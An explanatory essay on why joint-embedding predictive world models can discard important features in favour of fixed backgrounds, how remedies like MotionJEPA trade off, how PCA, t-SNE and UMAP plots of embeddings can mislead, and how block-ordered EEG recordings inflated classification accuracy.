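Sobal and colleagues also showed that an encoder can ignore the dot completely and still reach the lowest possible loss. Suppose the background consists of independent noise values drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. For every frame of sequence $i$, the encoder copies the same $D$ noise values into the embedding $s_{i}$. The predictor ignores the action and outputs its input unchanged. With $N$ sequences in a batch and $T$ predictions for each, the prediction loss is

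$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{TN} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert s_{i} - s_{i} \rVert^{2} = 0$$

VICReg's variance term is meant to prevent collapse. For each time step $t$ and each number $j$ in the embedding, it compares the standard deviation across the batch with a required minimum $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{(T+1)D} \sum_{t=1}^{T+1} \sum_{j=1}^{D} \max\left(0,\; \gamma - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{j,t} + \epsilon}\right)$$

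where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Every sequence has different noise, so $\mathrm{Var}_{j,t}$ equals $\sigma^{2}$, and the term is zero once $\sigma$ is at least $\gamma$. If the noise is too faint, the encoder can multiply the copied values by a constant.

The covariance term penalises pairs of numbers in the embedding that rise and fall together across the batch. The noise values are independent, so their covariance is zero, apart from chance correlations in a finite batch. All three terms are then zero, even though the embedding contains no information about the dot.

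The frames have 784 pixels and the embedding has 512 numbers, so random pixels can fill the whole embedding. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are often similar, so the covariance term would penalize a plain copy, and the encoder would first have to convert the pixels into uncorrelated components. The JEPAs failed with both kinds of background, so this extra step evidently didn't stop the background from crowding out the dot.

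For the contrastive JEPA, the positive pair is the predicted and actual embeddings of the same frame, and the negatives come from other sequences in the batch. With infinitely many negatives, InfoNCE reaches its minimum when positive pairs match exactly and the embeddings spread evenly over all directions. Embeddings that copy the background noise meet both conditions, because the noise stays the same within a sequence and its independent Gaussian values have no preferred direction. The shortcut works because every negative has a different background, as with video backgrounds in contrastive learning.

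This derivation proves that a useless encoder can reach the minimum loss, but not that training will produce such an encoder. A useful encoder can also reach zero prediction error, since the dot's current position and the action exactly determine its next position. Training may favour encoding the noise because the predictor can then return its input unchanged.

### Three dots

A further experiment replaced the background with two more dots. The model received the movements of one dot as actions, the second moved in the same way but without the model receiving its movements, and the third stayed still. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the probe, as a fraction of the square's width:

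| Method | Controlled dot | Randomly moving dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR's loss | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Trained on positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |

Sobal and colleagues conclude that both JEPAs captured only the stationary dot. The VICReg model's error on the controlled dot supports this, since it is higher than the untrained network's.

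I read the SimCLR results differently. The random dot's path is unpredictable, so 0.180 is about the best possible score for it, and SimCLR came close. The encoder must therefore have recorded roughly where that dot started. The error on the controlled dot is also 0.193, as expected if the encoder recorded its starting point but the predictor failed to account for its movement. A probe on the encoder's own embeddings would have shown whether the encoder or the predictor failed.

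### The lost ball in Pong

Four years later, the same kind of failure appeared in a newer world model, a JEPA called LeWorldModel, when Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) trained it on the video game Pong in *MotionJEPA*. LeWorldModel's penalty against collapse, SIGReg, pushes the embeddings towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in all directions. The Pong frames show a fast ball, two bats and a slowly changing score.

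The researchers trained on ten million four-frame episodes and froze the encoder. They then used six-layer networks as probes, instead of linear ones, to test whether the encoder had kept the information in any form. In the table, an error of 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. "Tuned" means the researchers searched for the best weight for the method's main extra loss.

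| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel, default | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| LeWorldModel with SIGReg over time, tuned | 0.022 | 0.972 | 1.002 |
| Inverse dynamics, tuned | 0.983 | 0.002 | 1.003 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

With default settings, training removed nearly all the information about the ball that the model had with random weights. It also removed the information about the bats, although the caption of the paper's first figure lists them among the things the model kept.

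Tuning recovered the bats and much of the ball, but the ball's error was still no better than the untrained encoder's. The tuned model also needed a SIGReg weight of 100 instead of 0.09. The researchers chose that weight by measuring how well a probe could read the game's true state, which someone with only unlabelled video couldn't do. Tuning helped much less in two more complex games.

The model could in principle have predicted the ball's motion, because the games are deterministic given the starting state and the actions, and the three frames the predictor receives are enough to estimate the ball's speed. The model still lost the ball, as happened with Sobal and colleagues' dot.

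In a game where a dinosaur jumps over cacti, the probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps, then rose to 1.0 by step 20,000, but the training loss curve showed no sign of this.

Even a small fixed cue can dominate the embedding. In the post *The Obsessed Encoder*, the Enigma Team (2026) added a small pattern to the frames. According to *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026), the pattern took over most of the embedding when it stayed fixed within each sequence, but the encoder ignored it when it changed at every frame. This matches Sobal and colleagues' contrast between fixed and changing noise, and suggests that the number of pixels a cue covers matters less for a JEPA than for a network that reconstructs pixels.

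### An unpredictable signal that matters

*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) tested the opposite case, in which the useful part of the image is impossible to predict. In frames of 12×12 pixels, a 3×3 patch in one corner showed one of two values, chosen at random at every step. An agent earned a reward if its action matched the patch's value. The rest of the frame was a moving pattern that followed a fixed rule.

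A linear probe read the patch from the JEPA's embeddings with 51% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A network trained to reconstruct the pixels preserved the patch perfectly. The JEPA hadn't collapsed, since its embeddings used about 40 dimensions. Enlarging the embedding from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised the probe's accuracy only from 51% to 56%.

Pendharkar attributes the loss to the patch being unpredictable, but one control condition complicates this. In that condition, the agent's action determined how the patch changed, so a JEPA that received the action could have predicted the change. Its accuracy was still only 51%. In a second environment, the JEPA's accuracy on the patch was 100% when the patch never changed and 61% when it changed at random. This supports the role of predictability, but an unchanging patch is also a slow feature, so either property could explain the difference.

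### Choosing features as a set

These experiments might suggest that a JEPA ranks features by how slow or predictable each one is. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, by Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, gave a feature-by-feature account of this kind for linear networks in 2024. Levy and colleagues argue that such rankings leave out how features help predict one another. A traffic light may change unpredictably, but its current colour helps predict whether a cyclist will ride or stop.

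Let $S$ be a set of features and $Y_{t}(S)$ their values at time $t$. A set is feasible if an encoder can represent it and its entropy equals that of the embedding, so that it exactly fills the available room. Levy and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a perfectly trained JEPA represents the feasible set

$$S^{\star} \in \arg\max_{S\ \text{feasible}} I(Y_{t}(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S))$$

Here $I$ is mutual information. The chosen set, which they call the predictive closure, is the one whose present values give the most information about its own next values.

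The proof assumes that the penalty against collapse gives every encoder's embeddings the same distribution, and therefore the same entropy $H$. It also assumes that the prediction errors follow a bell curve with equal variance $v$ in all $k$ dimensions. The lowest achievable squared error is then $kv$, and the mutual information between consecutive embeddings is

$$I = H - \frac{k}{2} \log(2\pi e v) - c$$

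where $c$ is a constant that depends on numerical precision. Only $v$ differs between encoders, so a lower prediction error always means more mutual information. The embedding and the full set of features it represents determine each other, so the same holds for the features.

Since all feasible sets have the same entropy, maximising this information is the same as minimising

$$H(Y_{t+1}(S) \mid X_{t}) + I(X_{t};\, Y_{t+1}(S) \mid Y_{t}(S))$$

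where $X_{t}$ is the whole current frame. The first term is the uncertainty about the set's next values that would remain even if the predictor had the whole frame. The second, which Levy and colleagues call predictive leakage, is the useful information in the frame that the set leaves out.

In an invented street scene, a traffic light turns red or green at random at each step. A cyclist rides at the next step if the light is green now, and stops if it is red. A shop sign flickers at random. The wall behind is one of four equally common colours and stays that colour throughout a recording. The embedding can hold two bits.

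| Features represented | Remaining uncertainty | Predictive leakage | Information about own future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist and sign | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Cyclist and light | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Wall colour | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Neither the cyclist nor the light helps predict its own future, but together they provide one bit of predictive information, because the light predicts what the cyclist will do. Encoding the cyclist with the light is therefore better than encoding it with the sign, though the wall provides more predictive information than either pair. An unpredictable feature can stay in the embedding if it helps predict others, but a fixed background can still displace it when capacity is limited.

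The formula also applies to the clock from the harbour example. A clock that shows seconds isn't a slow feature, but its current reading determines the next one, so, like a wall, it adds nothing to either term.

Pendharkar's patch fits the theory because it didn't help predict anything else in the frame. Sobal and colleagues' result fits less well. Levy and colleagues explain that a fixed background adds nothing to the sum, but a dot adds nothing either when the predictor is given its movements. The formula therefore ranks the two equally, so some other property, such as how easily a network learns each feature, must determine the outcome.

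### Tests of the theory

To test the traffic-light prediction, Levy and colleagues trained JEPAs on frames containing two photographs and a small light. One photograph stayed in the next frame and the other changed. With probability $q$, the light determined which one changed, and otherwise the choice was random. The light's next colour was always a coin flip. They limited the embedding to three numbers to make features compete.

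As $q$ rose from 0 to 1, a probe became better at reading the light. Nothing else about the light changed, so this is good evidence that a feature's usefulness for predicting others affects whether a JEPA keeps it. As a check at $q = 1$, the researchers found that the predicted embedding was closer to the actual next frame than to an impossible one in 77.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% with shuffled predictions.

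Another experiment used two pairs of photographs, A/B and C/D, in which each photograph could be copied to its partner's position in the next frame. The average copying probability in A/B was always 80%. The researchers raised the average in C/D from 75% to 95% by making the copying from C to D more reliable. In all three training runs, the embeddings represented A/B better when the C/D average was 75%, and C/D better when it was 95%. The encoder therefore lost information about A/B even though nothing about that pair had changed.

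A highly predictable group can also be too large to fit. The researchers compared A/B, now with a copying probability of 85%, with a cycle of photographs that averaged 93%. The cycle had the advantage when it contained two photographs, but A/B had the advantage in all three runs when the cycle contained sixteen. With a weaker penalty against collapse, A/B had the advantage over the sixteen-photograph cycle in only one of three runs. The photographs also shrank from 90 to 32 pixels as their number grew, so the cycle's decline may be partly because smaller images are harder to read.

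The theory describes the best possible encoder rather than the one that training finds. If the errors don't follow the assumed bell curve, minimising the prediction loss only maximises a lower bound on the mutual information. The experiments test the direction of each effect in tiny networks, so they can't show how often a large model trained on street video would retain a real traffic light in its embedding.

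### Remedies and their costs

Subtracting each frame from the next removes a fixed background before the encoder can use it. Sobal and colleagues suggested using these differences or optical flow as the input, but warned that this also discards backgrounds that matter. For example, a robot can't plan a route around a table that is missing from its input.

MotionJEPA avoids this by using the difference only as a target. Its main encoder still processes ordinary frames. A second encoder turns the difference between two frames into an embedding $d_{t}$, and a small network has to predict $d_{t}$ from the two frames' embeddings $z_{t}$ and $z_{t+1}$. The extra loss is

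$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DISReg}} = \lambda_{z}\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(z) + \lambda_{d}\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(d) + \lambda_{\text{pred}} \lVert d_{t} - \hat{d}_{t} \rVert^{2}$$

where $\hat{d}_{t}$ is the prediction. If the frame embeddings leave out the ball, the network can't work out how the picture changed. The penalty on $d$ keeps the difference embeddings from collapsing, which would make them trivial to predict.

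Karmann and colleagues tested the method on four control tasks, with a wood texture added as a background that stayed fixed within each episode. The table gives the average share of successful plans:

| Method | 25 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 20.4% | 11.8% |
| LeWorldModel with SIGReg over batch and time together | 41.7% | 31.9% |
| Inverse dynamics | 77.2% | 59.3% |
| MotionJEPA | 81.8% | 70.3% |
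| MotionJEPA without the penalty on frame embeddings | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| MotionJEPA and inverse dynamics | 86.4% | 71.6% |

MotionJEPA needs two additional networks, but only during training. A moving camera is likely to be a harder problem, because the edges of a motionless wall would then appear in the difference image too. The wood texture never moved in these tests, so they don't show how well the method handles camera motion.

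Inverse dynamics, which also did well in these tests, requires recorded actions, which most video lacks. It also gives the encoder no reason to keep anything that actions don't affect. It lost the stationary dot in Sobal and colleagues' experiment, and the ball and the score in Pong. In one of the control tasks, a robot arm has to reach a target that its actions don't move. The error in reading the target's position was 0.125 with inverse dynamics, 0.052 with LeWorldModel and 0.046 with MotionJEPA.

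Inverse dynamics worked for Pendharkar's patch only when the agent's actions already depended on the patch and so served as labels for it. With random actions, accuracy was 52%.

Forcing the embeddings to vary over time directly targets the fixed-background problem, but it can cause the opposite failure. In the Pong table, the version with SIGReg over time kept the ball but lost the bats and the score.

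An auxiliary loss can protect a feature if someone knows in advance that it matters. Pendharkar trained a JEPA to predict the reward as well. With reward labels on 2% of the steps, the probe's accuracy on the patch rose to 77%, and with 5% it reached 100%. The encoder didn't keep a similar patch that had no effect on the reward, which is efficient for one task but a drawback if a later task needs that patch.

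Levy and colleagues found that such a loss can affect features it doesn't target. When they trained the encoder to help reconstruct photograph C, it also represented C's partner D better, often at the expense of A and B. At the highest loss weight, a probe could detect D almost as accurately as C. They ran each setting only once, but the same pattern appeared at three strengths of the penalty against collapse. An engineer could therefore protect a feature that is hard to label by targeting a related one, but would also need to check whether the encoder represented other features worse.

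Using longer time steps requires no labels or extra networks. Levy and colleagues point out that what counts as slow depends on the interval between frames. A shadow on a wall barely moves in a second but moves a long way in an hour, so a longer step makes it harder to predict. But a longer step also makes people and vehicles harder to predict, and it doesn't help with a background that stays fixed for the whole recording. LeWorldModel failed in the control tasks with the wood texture even though it was trained on only every fifth frame.

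## What two-dimensional plots of embeddings can and cannot show

The loss curve did not show that Karmann and colleagues' encoder had stopped representing the dinosaur. To find out what an encoder has learned, many engineers plot its embeddings, reducing each list of several hundred numbers to two and drawing one dot per frame. If the dots from a video form a smooth thread from the first frame to the last, the encoder may have learned to represent time, but embeddings that drift at random form the same thread.

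### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most. If $\bar{z}$ is the average of $n$ embeddings $z_{1}$ to $z_{n}$, the first component is the direction $v$ of length 1 that maximises

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(v \cdot (z_{i} - \bar{z})\right)^{2}$$

The second component is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. A PCA plot usually shows each embedding's position along the first two components.

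This projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two dots that are far apart in the plot are at least as far apart in the full embedding, but two dots that touch may differ greatly in a direction the plot leaves out. The plot also mainly shows the directions in which the embeddings vary most. As with nearest neighbours, it may therefore miss a dancer's pose that a linear probe can read.

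Principal components themselves reveal little about the shape of the data. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, show that a simple cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur can all have the same principal components.

### Smooth curves from random walks

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, calculated what PCA does to a path that has no destination. A point starts at zero in a space of $d$ dimensions and takes $n$ steps, each an independent random change $\xi_{t}$ that averages zero:

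$$x_{t} = x_{t-1} + \xi_{t}$$

They proved that when $n$ is large and $d$ is much larger still, the point's position along component $k$ at step $t$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_{k}}{n}} \cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{k}$ measures the variance along that component. In so many dimensions, the random steps are almost exactly at right angles to one another, so their details drop out of the calculation. What remains is the rule that each position equals the previous one plus a step. Written as a matrix, this rule approaches a circulant matrix as the walk gets longer, which means that each row repeats the one above it, shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix, which determine the components here, are waves.

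For a long walk, $\lambda_{k}$ is proportional to $1/k^{2}$. Since $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^{2}/6$, component $k$ holds a share of the variance equal to

$$\rho_{k} = \frac{6}{\pi^{2} k^{2}}$$

In a random walk, the first principal component captures 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. A two-dimensional plot of the walk therefore captures about 76% of the variance, which an engineer could easily mistake for evidence of a simple pattern.

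The point moves steadily from one end of the first component to the other, while along the second it moves one way and then returns. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^{2}\theta - 1$, the two components together trace a parabola, with the first and last steps at opposite tips and the middle of the walk at the bend. Colouring the dots by time gives a perfect gradient along this arch. Other pairs of components trace more complex Lissajous curves, the figures that a point traces when it oscillates in two directions at once.

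In a simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the paths matched the formula closely. With 1,000 steps in 1,000 dimensions and a less uniform kind of noise, they were rougher but still recognisable. The second simulation is closer to video, where the number of frames can easily equal or exceed the number of dimensions.

The curves do depend on how long the path keeps drifting. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also simulated walks with a pull towards the origin:

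$$x_{t} = (1 - \alpha)\, x_{t-1} + \xi_{t}$$

Positions from more than roughly $1/\alpha$ steps ago have little effect on such a walk. Over 1,000 steps, the curves looked almost the same as before with $\alpha = 0.0001$, deviated visibly with $\alpha = 0.001$, and were unrecognisable with $\alpha = 0.1$. By analogy, frames from a slowly panning camera, or from a scene where a shadow moves all afternoon, should form a smooth curve. Frames of a person repeating the same exercise every few seconds in front of a fixed wall should not, because their embeddings keep returning to earlier values.

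Researchers also use PCA to plot how a network's weights change during training. In one such plot, the path of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier, strongly resembled a random walk, apart from extra variance along the first component. Yet the network was clearly learning, since it reached 71.46% accuracy on ImageNet. A reader therefore can't tell from a plot that resembles a random walk whether anything meaningful happened.

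Standard checks on the number of components may not help. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, studied economic data whose values drift over time without any common cause. A few components still explained nearly all the variation. Both the scree plot, which shows the variance of each component, and the usual statistical criteria suggested that there were a few hidden factors.

### Phantom oscillations

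PCA can produce waves from data that isn't a random walk. Max Shinn's 2023 paper *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, the subject of Dyer and Kording's commentary, identifies two conditions that cause them. One is smoothness, meaning neighbouring values in time or space are similar. The other is a shift, as when the same signal occurs slightly earlier in some measurements than in others. The paper's code, *figures from pca paper* (2024), covers brain scans, recordings from monkeys, and simulated noise in which slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones.

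Smooth data varies mostly through slow changes, so a slow wave captures a lot of the variance. The next component has to be at right angles to it, and a faster wave can be. Dyer and Kording point out that many different signals share the same slow changes, so very different datasets can have similar components.

A simulation by Konstantin (2012) isolates the effect of shifts. It starts with 50 random values, each repeated five times, and makes 1,000 copies of this series, each shifted by a random amount. The principal components of these copies are sine and cosine waves, although the original series is not periodic.

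*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains how even a single event can produce several components. Suppose each measurement $i$ records the same bump $z(t)$ with strength $a_{i}$ and a small time shift $\tau_{i}$. Then

$$y_{i}(t) = a_{i}\, z(t + \tau_{i}) \approx a_{i}\, z(t) + a_{i} \tau_{i}\, z'(t)$$

where $z'$ is the bump's rate of change. PCA returns one component shaped like the bump and another shaped like its rate of change. In the harbour video, one number in the embedding might respond to a ferry's bow and another to its stern a few frames later. A plot of the two components would then show a loop, even though the ferry only passed once.

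*From Neurons to Neutrons (2024)* describes how, in phantom oscillations, each component typically has its own frequency and the lower frequencies explain more of the variance. A departure from this pattern makes a phantom oscillation less likely, but a curve that fits it may still be meaningful.

### When a curve does reflect learning

Plots of embeddings from networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, can show curves that training must have created. The network receives each number as a separate symbol with its own random starting embedding, so before training nothing makes the embeddings of 7 and 8 more alike than those of 7 and 30. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks (2025)* reports Lissajous curves in PCA plots of the trained embeddings. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into its frequencies,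 showed that the two plotted components carried different frequencies that the network had learned.

Neighbouring video frames have nearly the same pixels. Even an encoder with random weights often gives similar images similar embeddings, so the embedding changes gradually as the picture does. When plotted in two dimensions, the frames then form a curve in the order they were recorded, whether or not training rewarded the encoder for representing time.

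A linear probe that predicts each frame's time can be misleading for the same reason. In a random walk, the position along the first component changes steadily from start to finish. A probe trained on every second step could therefore estimate the time of the steps in between well. It would fail on a new walk, which drifts in a different direction. Testing the probe on other recordings shows whether the encoder represents time consistently or the embeddings drifted during one video.

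### How t-SNE and UMAP arrange the dots

PCA plots show large differences best. Two other common methods, t-SNE and UMAP, try instead to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it. For every embedding $z_{i}$, t-SNE converts distances into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z_{i} - z_{j} \rVert^{2} / 2\sigma_{i}^{2})}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert z_{i} - z_{k} \rVert^{2} / 2\sigma_{i}^{2})}$$

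The width $\sigma_{i}$ is different for every point. The program chooses it to match a setting called the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count. It then averages the probabilities for each pair in both directions to get $p_{ij}$, and computes similar probabilities $q_{ij}$ from the distances between the dots in the plot, using a curve that falls off more slowly. Finally, it moves the dots to reduce

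$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Because $p_{ij}$ multiplies each term, separating two true neighbours is costly, while placing two unrelated points close together costs much less.

These formulas explain why the size of a cluster in a t-SNE plot means little. If two groups of embeddings are identical except that one is ten times as spread out, t-SNE uses widths ten times as large for that group, and the probabilities within the two groups are the same. The gaps between clusters are also unreliable. At a distance of ten widths, the exponential is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, so moving a group ten times farther away hardly changes the probabilities.

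UMAP builds a network of links between each point and its $k$ nearest neighbours. The strength of a link is

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\, d_{ij} - \rho_{i})}{\sigma_{i}}\right)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two embeddings and $\rho_{i}$ is the distance from point $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always gets a strength of 1, however far away it is. UMAP then arranges the dots so that strongly linked points are close together. A separate setting, the minimum distance, controls how tightly the dots may bunch, so a compact cluster can simply be the result of a low setting.

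Near-duplicate frames cause the same problem for both methods as for neighbour search in video. Suppose a collection has 50 videos of 200 frames each and the engineer sets the number of neighbours to 30. All 30 of a frame's neighbours can come from its own video, and the plot then shows 50 islands or threads. The plot would look much the same if the encoder could also match actions across videos, because those matches would fall outside the nearest 30.

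With four widely spaced frames from each video, a frame can have only three neighbours from its own video. The same setting of 30 then forces the method to use similarities between videos, and the plot may show groups of actions that the first plot hid. Setting the number of neighbours very low can cause the opposite error, because a continuous thread can break wherever the picture changes a little faster, and the pieces look like separate clusters.

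*Quantifying T cell morphodynamics and migration in 3D collagen matrices (2024)* reanalyses an earlier study of how moving immune cells change shape. It concludes that several peaks, or clusters, in the earlier study's map seem to be artefacts of t-SNE. The earlier study also reported a 100-second oscillation in the second principal component, which the reanalysis attributes to another processing step, a wavelet transform.

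The plots are useful despite such errors. Nonlinear methods can reveal shapes that PCA misses. Dyer and Kording note that isomap, which measures distances along the data, would identify the dinosaur outline as a single bent line. A plot also shows thousands of frames at once, while an engineer can only inspect the neighbours of a few. An unexpected cluster might be a set of duplicate videos, footage from a broken camera or an action that nobody thought to label.

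PCA plots have also led to good hypotheses. According to *From Neurons to Neutrons*, researchers used plots of number embeddings to work out a complete hypothesis for how a network performs modular addition, which they could then test on the network.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers (2025)* shows how to check a suggestive plot against other evidence. It uses PCA to follow how networks' outputs changed during training, and finds a turning point in the path. Random walks also produce such turns, so the paper interprets this one as meaningful only because the loss on unfamiliar data followed the same trend.

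### Threads early in training

A thread can also be a temporary stage. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, studied a simplified form of Barlow Twins, which makes the embeddings of a positive pair agree while keeping the numbers in each embedding uncorrelated. For a linear encoder with $d$ output dimensions and suitable starting weights, the loss is

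$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} (1 - \gamma_{j} s_{j}^{2})^{2}$$

Here $s_{j}$ is how strongly the encoder responds to direction $j$ in the data. The number $\gamma_{j}$ is large if the data varies a lot in that direction and the two members of a pair agree about it. Training starts with every $s_{j}$ close to zero, so the loss is close to $d$. Each direction then stays near zero until about

$$\tau_{j} = \frac{-\log(s_{j}^{2}(0)\, \gamma_{j})}{8 \gamma_{j}}$$

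after which it grows quickly and the loss falls by 1. For example, with $s_{j}^{2}(0) = 10^{-6}$, a direction with $\gamma_{j} = 4$ appears at time 0.39 and one with $\gamma_{j} = 1$ at time 1.73. If these are the two strongest directions, the embeddings lie almost on a straight line for most of the time up to 1.73.

Simon and colleagues found similar steps in ResNet-50 encoders trained on photographs with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg. The steps were clearest with small starting weights. With standard settings, Barlow Twins and VICReg seemed to learn a few dimensions at a time, but the researchers did not immediately see steps with BYOL.

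In a plain-language account, also titled *On the stepwise nature of self-supervised learning*, Simon (2023) describes embeddings that start at a single point, spread along a curve and then fill a surface. The encoders sometimes learned the picture's average hue and saturation first. In outdoor video, both change with the daylight, so an early plot could show frames in order of time before the encoder has learned much else.

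That application to video is an inference, since the experiments used still images. An engineer can check it by plotting embeddings from several saved versions of the encoder and counting how many dimensions each version uses. Each unused dimension adds about 1 to the simplified Barlow Twins loss, so training keeps pushing the encoder to fill it. But the new dimensions may hold unwanted cues, as when the JEPAs of Sobal and colleagues filled their embeddings with fixed noise.

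### Three colourings and their controls

A more informative plot mixes frames from several recordings. For the four cameras in the harbour example, one could take a frame every five minutes over 12 hours, giving 144 frames per camera and 576 dots. The engineer computes the layout once and prints it three times, with the dots coloured by time of day, by camera, and by content, such as whether a person is in view. The content should occur with every camera and at many hours, or its colours will match those for camera or time of day regardless of what the model has learned.

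Beside these plots belongs one from an untrained encoder of the same architecture, with the same frames and colours. A comparison with time-shuffled data is also useful, but shuffling the order of the frames does nothing. *Universal prediction of cell-cycle position using transfer learning* demonstrates this with simulated gene activity at 1,000 time points: PCA gives equivalent components before and after scrambling the order. The variance of a set of points doesn't depend on the order in which they are listed. Other controls change more:

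| Control | What stays the same | What a difference from the real plot suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each number in the embedding separately within a video | The values of each number | The embeddings have some structure, possibly just gradual change |
| Simulate a random walk with steps of the same size | Gradual change | The pattern involves more than drift |
| Pretrain again with positives from random moments of the same video | The videos and the type of loss | Using neighbouring frames as pairs affected the pattern |

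*The purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the random walk as the "null hypothesis" for ordered data. A random walk is a stricter comparison than separate shuffling, because almost any video would pass the shuffling test. Pretraining the model again takes the most compute, but it is the only one of these controls that tests the effect of the training objective.

Neuroscientists use a variant of PCA called jPCA to look for rotating patterns in the activity of many brain cells, and they have argued for years about which shuffles of the data are a fair test of those patterns. *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements* inverted part of the activity in half of the conditions, which kept each electrode's signal equally complex but disrupted the relations between electrodes. The rotations largely disappeared, which suggested that they weren't simply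 an artifact of jPCA.

But according to *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, other researchers found that the original shuffles could not distinguish meaningful rotations from trivial ones. Later researchers concluded that such shuffles destroyed the data instead of testing whether the rotations were trivial, and proposed a more complex procedure. A pattern that disappears after shuffling may therefore depend on any property the shuffle removed.

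PCA gives the same layout each time, apart from mirror images, so the engineer only needs to retrain the encoder from different random starting weights. With t-SNE and UMAP, the engineer should also vary the starting layout and the number of neighbours, including values larger than the number of frames from one video. Any pattern that persists still needs to be confirmed in the full embeddings, for example by counting neighbours or measuring how well clusters agree with time.

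### Reading the plots

If the frames of all four cameras lie along one curve, with the harbour at 14:05 next to the kitchen at 14:05, independent drift is an unlikely explanation, because four recordings would have no reason to drift in the same direction. If the untrained encoder doesn't align them, training has made the encoder represent something the cameras share at the same hour. This could be the printed clock, the daylight or a daily routine such as lunch. Painting over the clock and recomputing the embeddings would show how much the alignment depends on it.

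If the plot shows a separate thread for each camera, with time running smoothly along it, it is much weaker evidence of a shortcut. The cameras' different backgrounds explain the separation, and gradual change in the images explains the order. As with neighbour counts, the untrained encoder must mix the cameras for the separation to suggest that training taught the encoder to group frames by recording. Even then, the order within each thread isn't evidence that the encoder represents time.

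The most encouraging result is a plot in which frames that show a person cluster together, with different hours and cameras mixed within the cluster. If the untrained encoder doesn't produce this grouping, the trained encoder has probably learned something about people. It may still represent time in directions that the plot doesn't show. A linear probe for the time of day, trained on one day's recordings and tested on another's, could detect this.

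## Brain recordings classified by time of recording instead of the image seen

If a probe's training and test data come from the same stretch of a recording, the probe may appear to measure content when it only measures time. A dispute over brain recordings shows how large this effect can be. The classifiers were supervised, meaning that they learned from category labels, so the dispute is not an example of a shortcut in pretraining. But the fault was in the test, and the same fault can affect a test of any pretrained encoder.

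In *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (2016), Spampinato and colleagues trained a network to classify the kind of object a person was looking at from electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. Six people viewed 2,000 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 40 categories, according to Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), who re-examined the work in *Training on the test set?*. The network classified 82.9% of the test recordings correctly, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Earlier work had reached 29% with 12 categories.

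Each photograph stayed on screen for half a second, and all 50 photographs of a category appeared in a single block. All of a person's recordings for one category therefore came from the same 25 seconds, and every test recording was made within seconds of training recordings with the same label. EEG voltages also drift slowly, for instance because the electrical potential of the skin changes. A classifier could use this drift to identify the block, and so predict the right category without using the brain's response to the photograph.

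### Labels that follow the block

Li and colleagues ran the original code on the released data and got 93.7% accuracy. They then cut each recording down to a single one-millisecond reading of the electrodes, taken at a random moment, and accuracy was still 92.9%. The response to a picture unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds, so a classifier that used it should do much worse with one reading from an unknown moment. A slowly drifting voltage hardly changes in that time, so a classifier that used the drift should do about as well as before.

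They also recorded a new volunteer viewing the same photographs, once in the original blocks and once in random order. For the random-order session, they tried labeling each recording by the photograph's category and, separately, by its position in the sequence, with label 1 for the first 50 photographs, label 2 for the next 50, and so on.

The table gives the accuracy of a small convolutional network and a support vector machine (SVM), which separates categories with flat boundaries. The filter removes slow drift by keeping only signals between 14 and 71 cycles a second.

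| Order and labels | SVM, unfiltered | Network, unfiltered | SVM, filtered | Network, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, image category | 100.0% | 85.9% | 4.5% | 60.5% |
| Random order, image category | 2.7% | 2.1% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Random order, block number | 100.0% | 95.4% | 2.7% | 47.7% |

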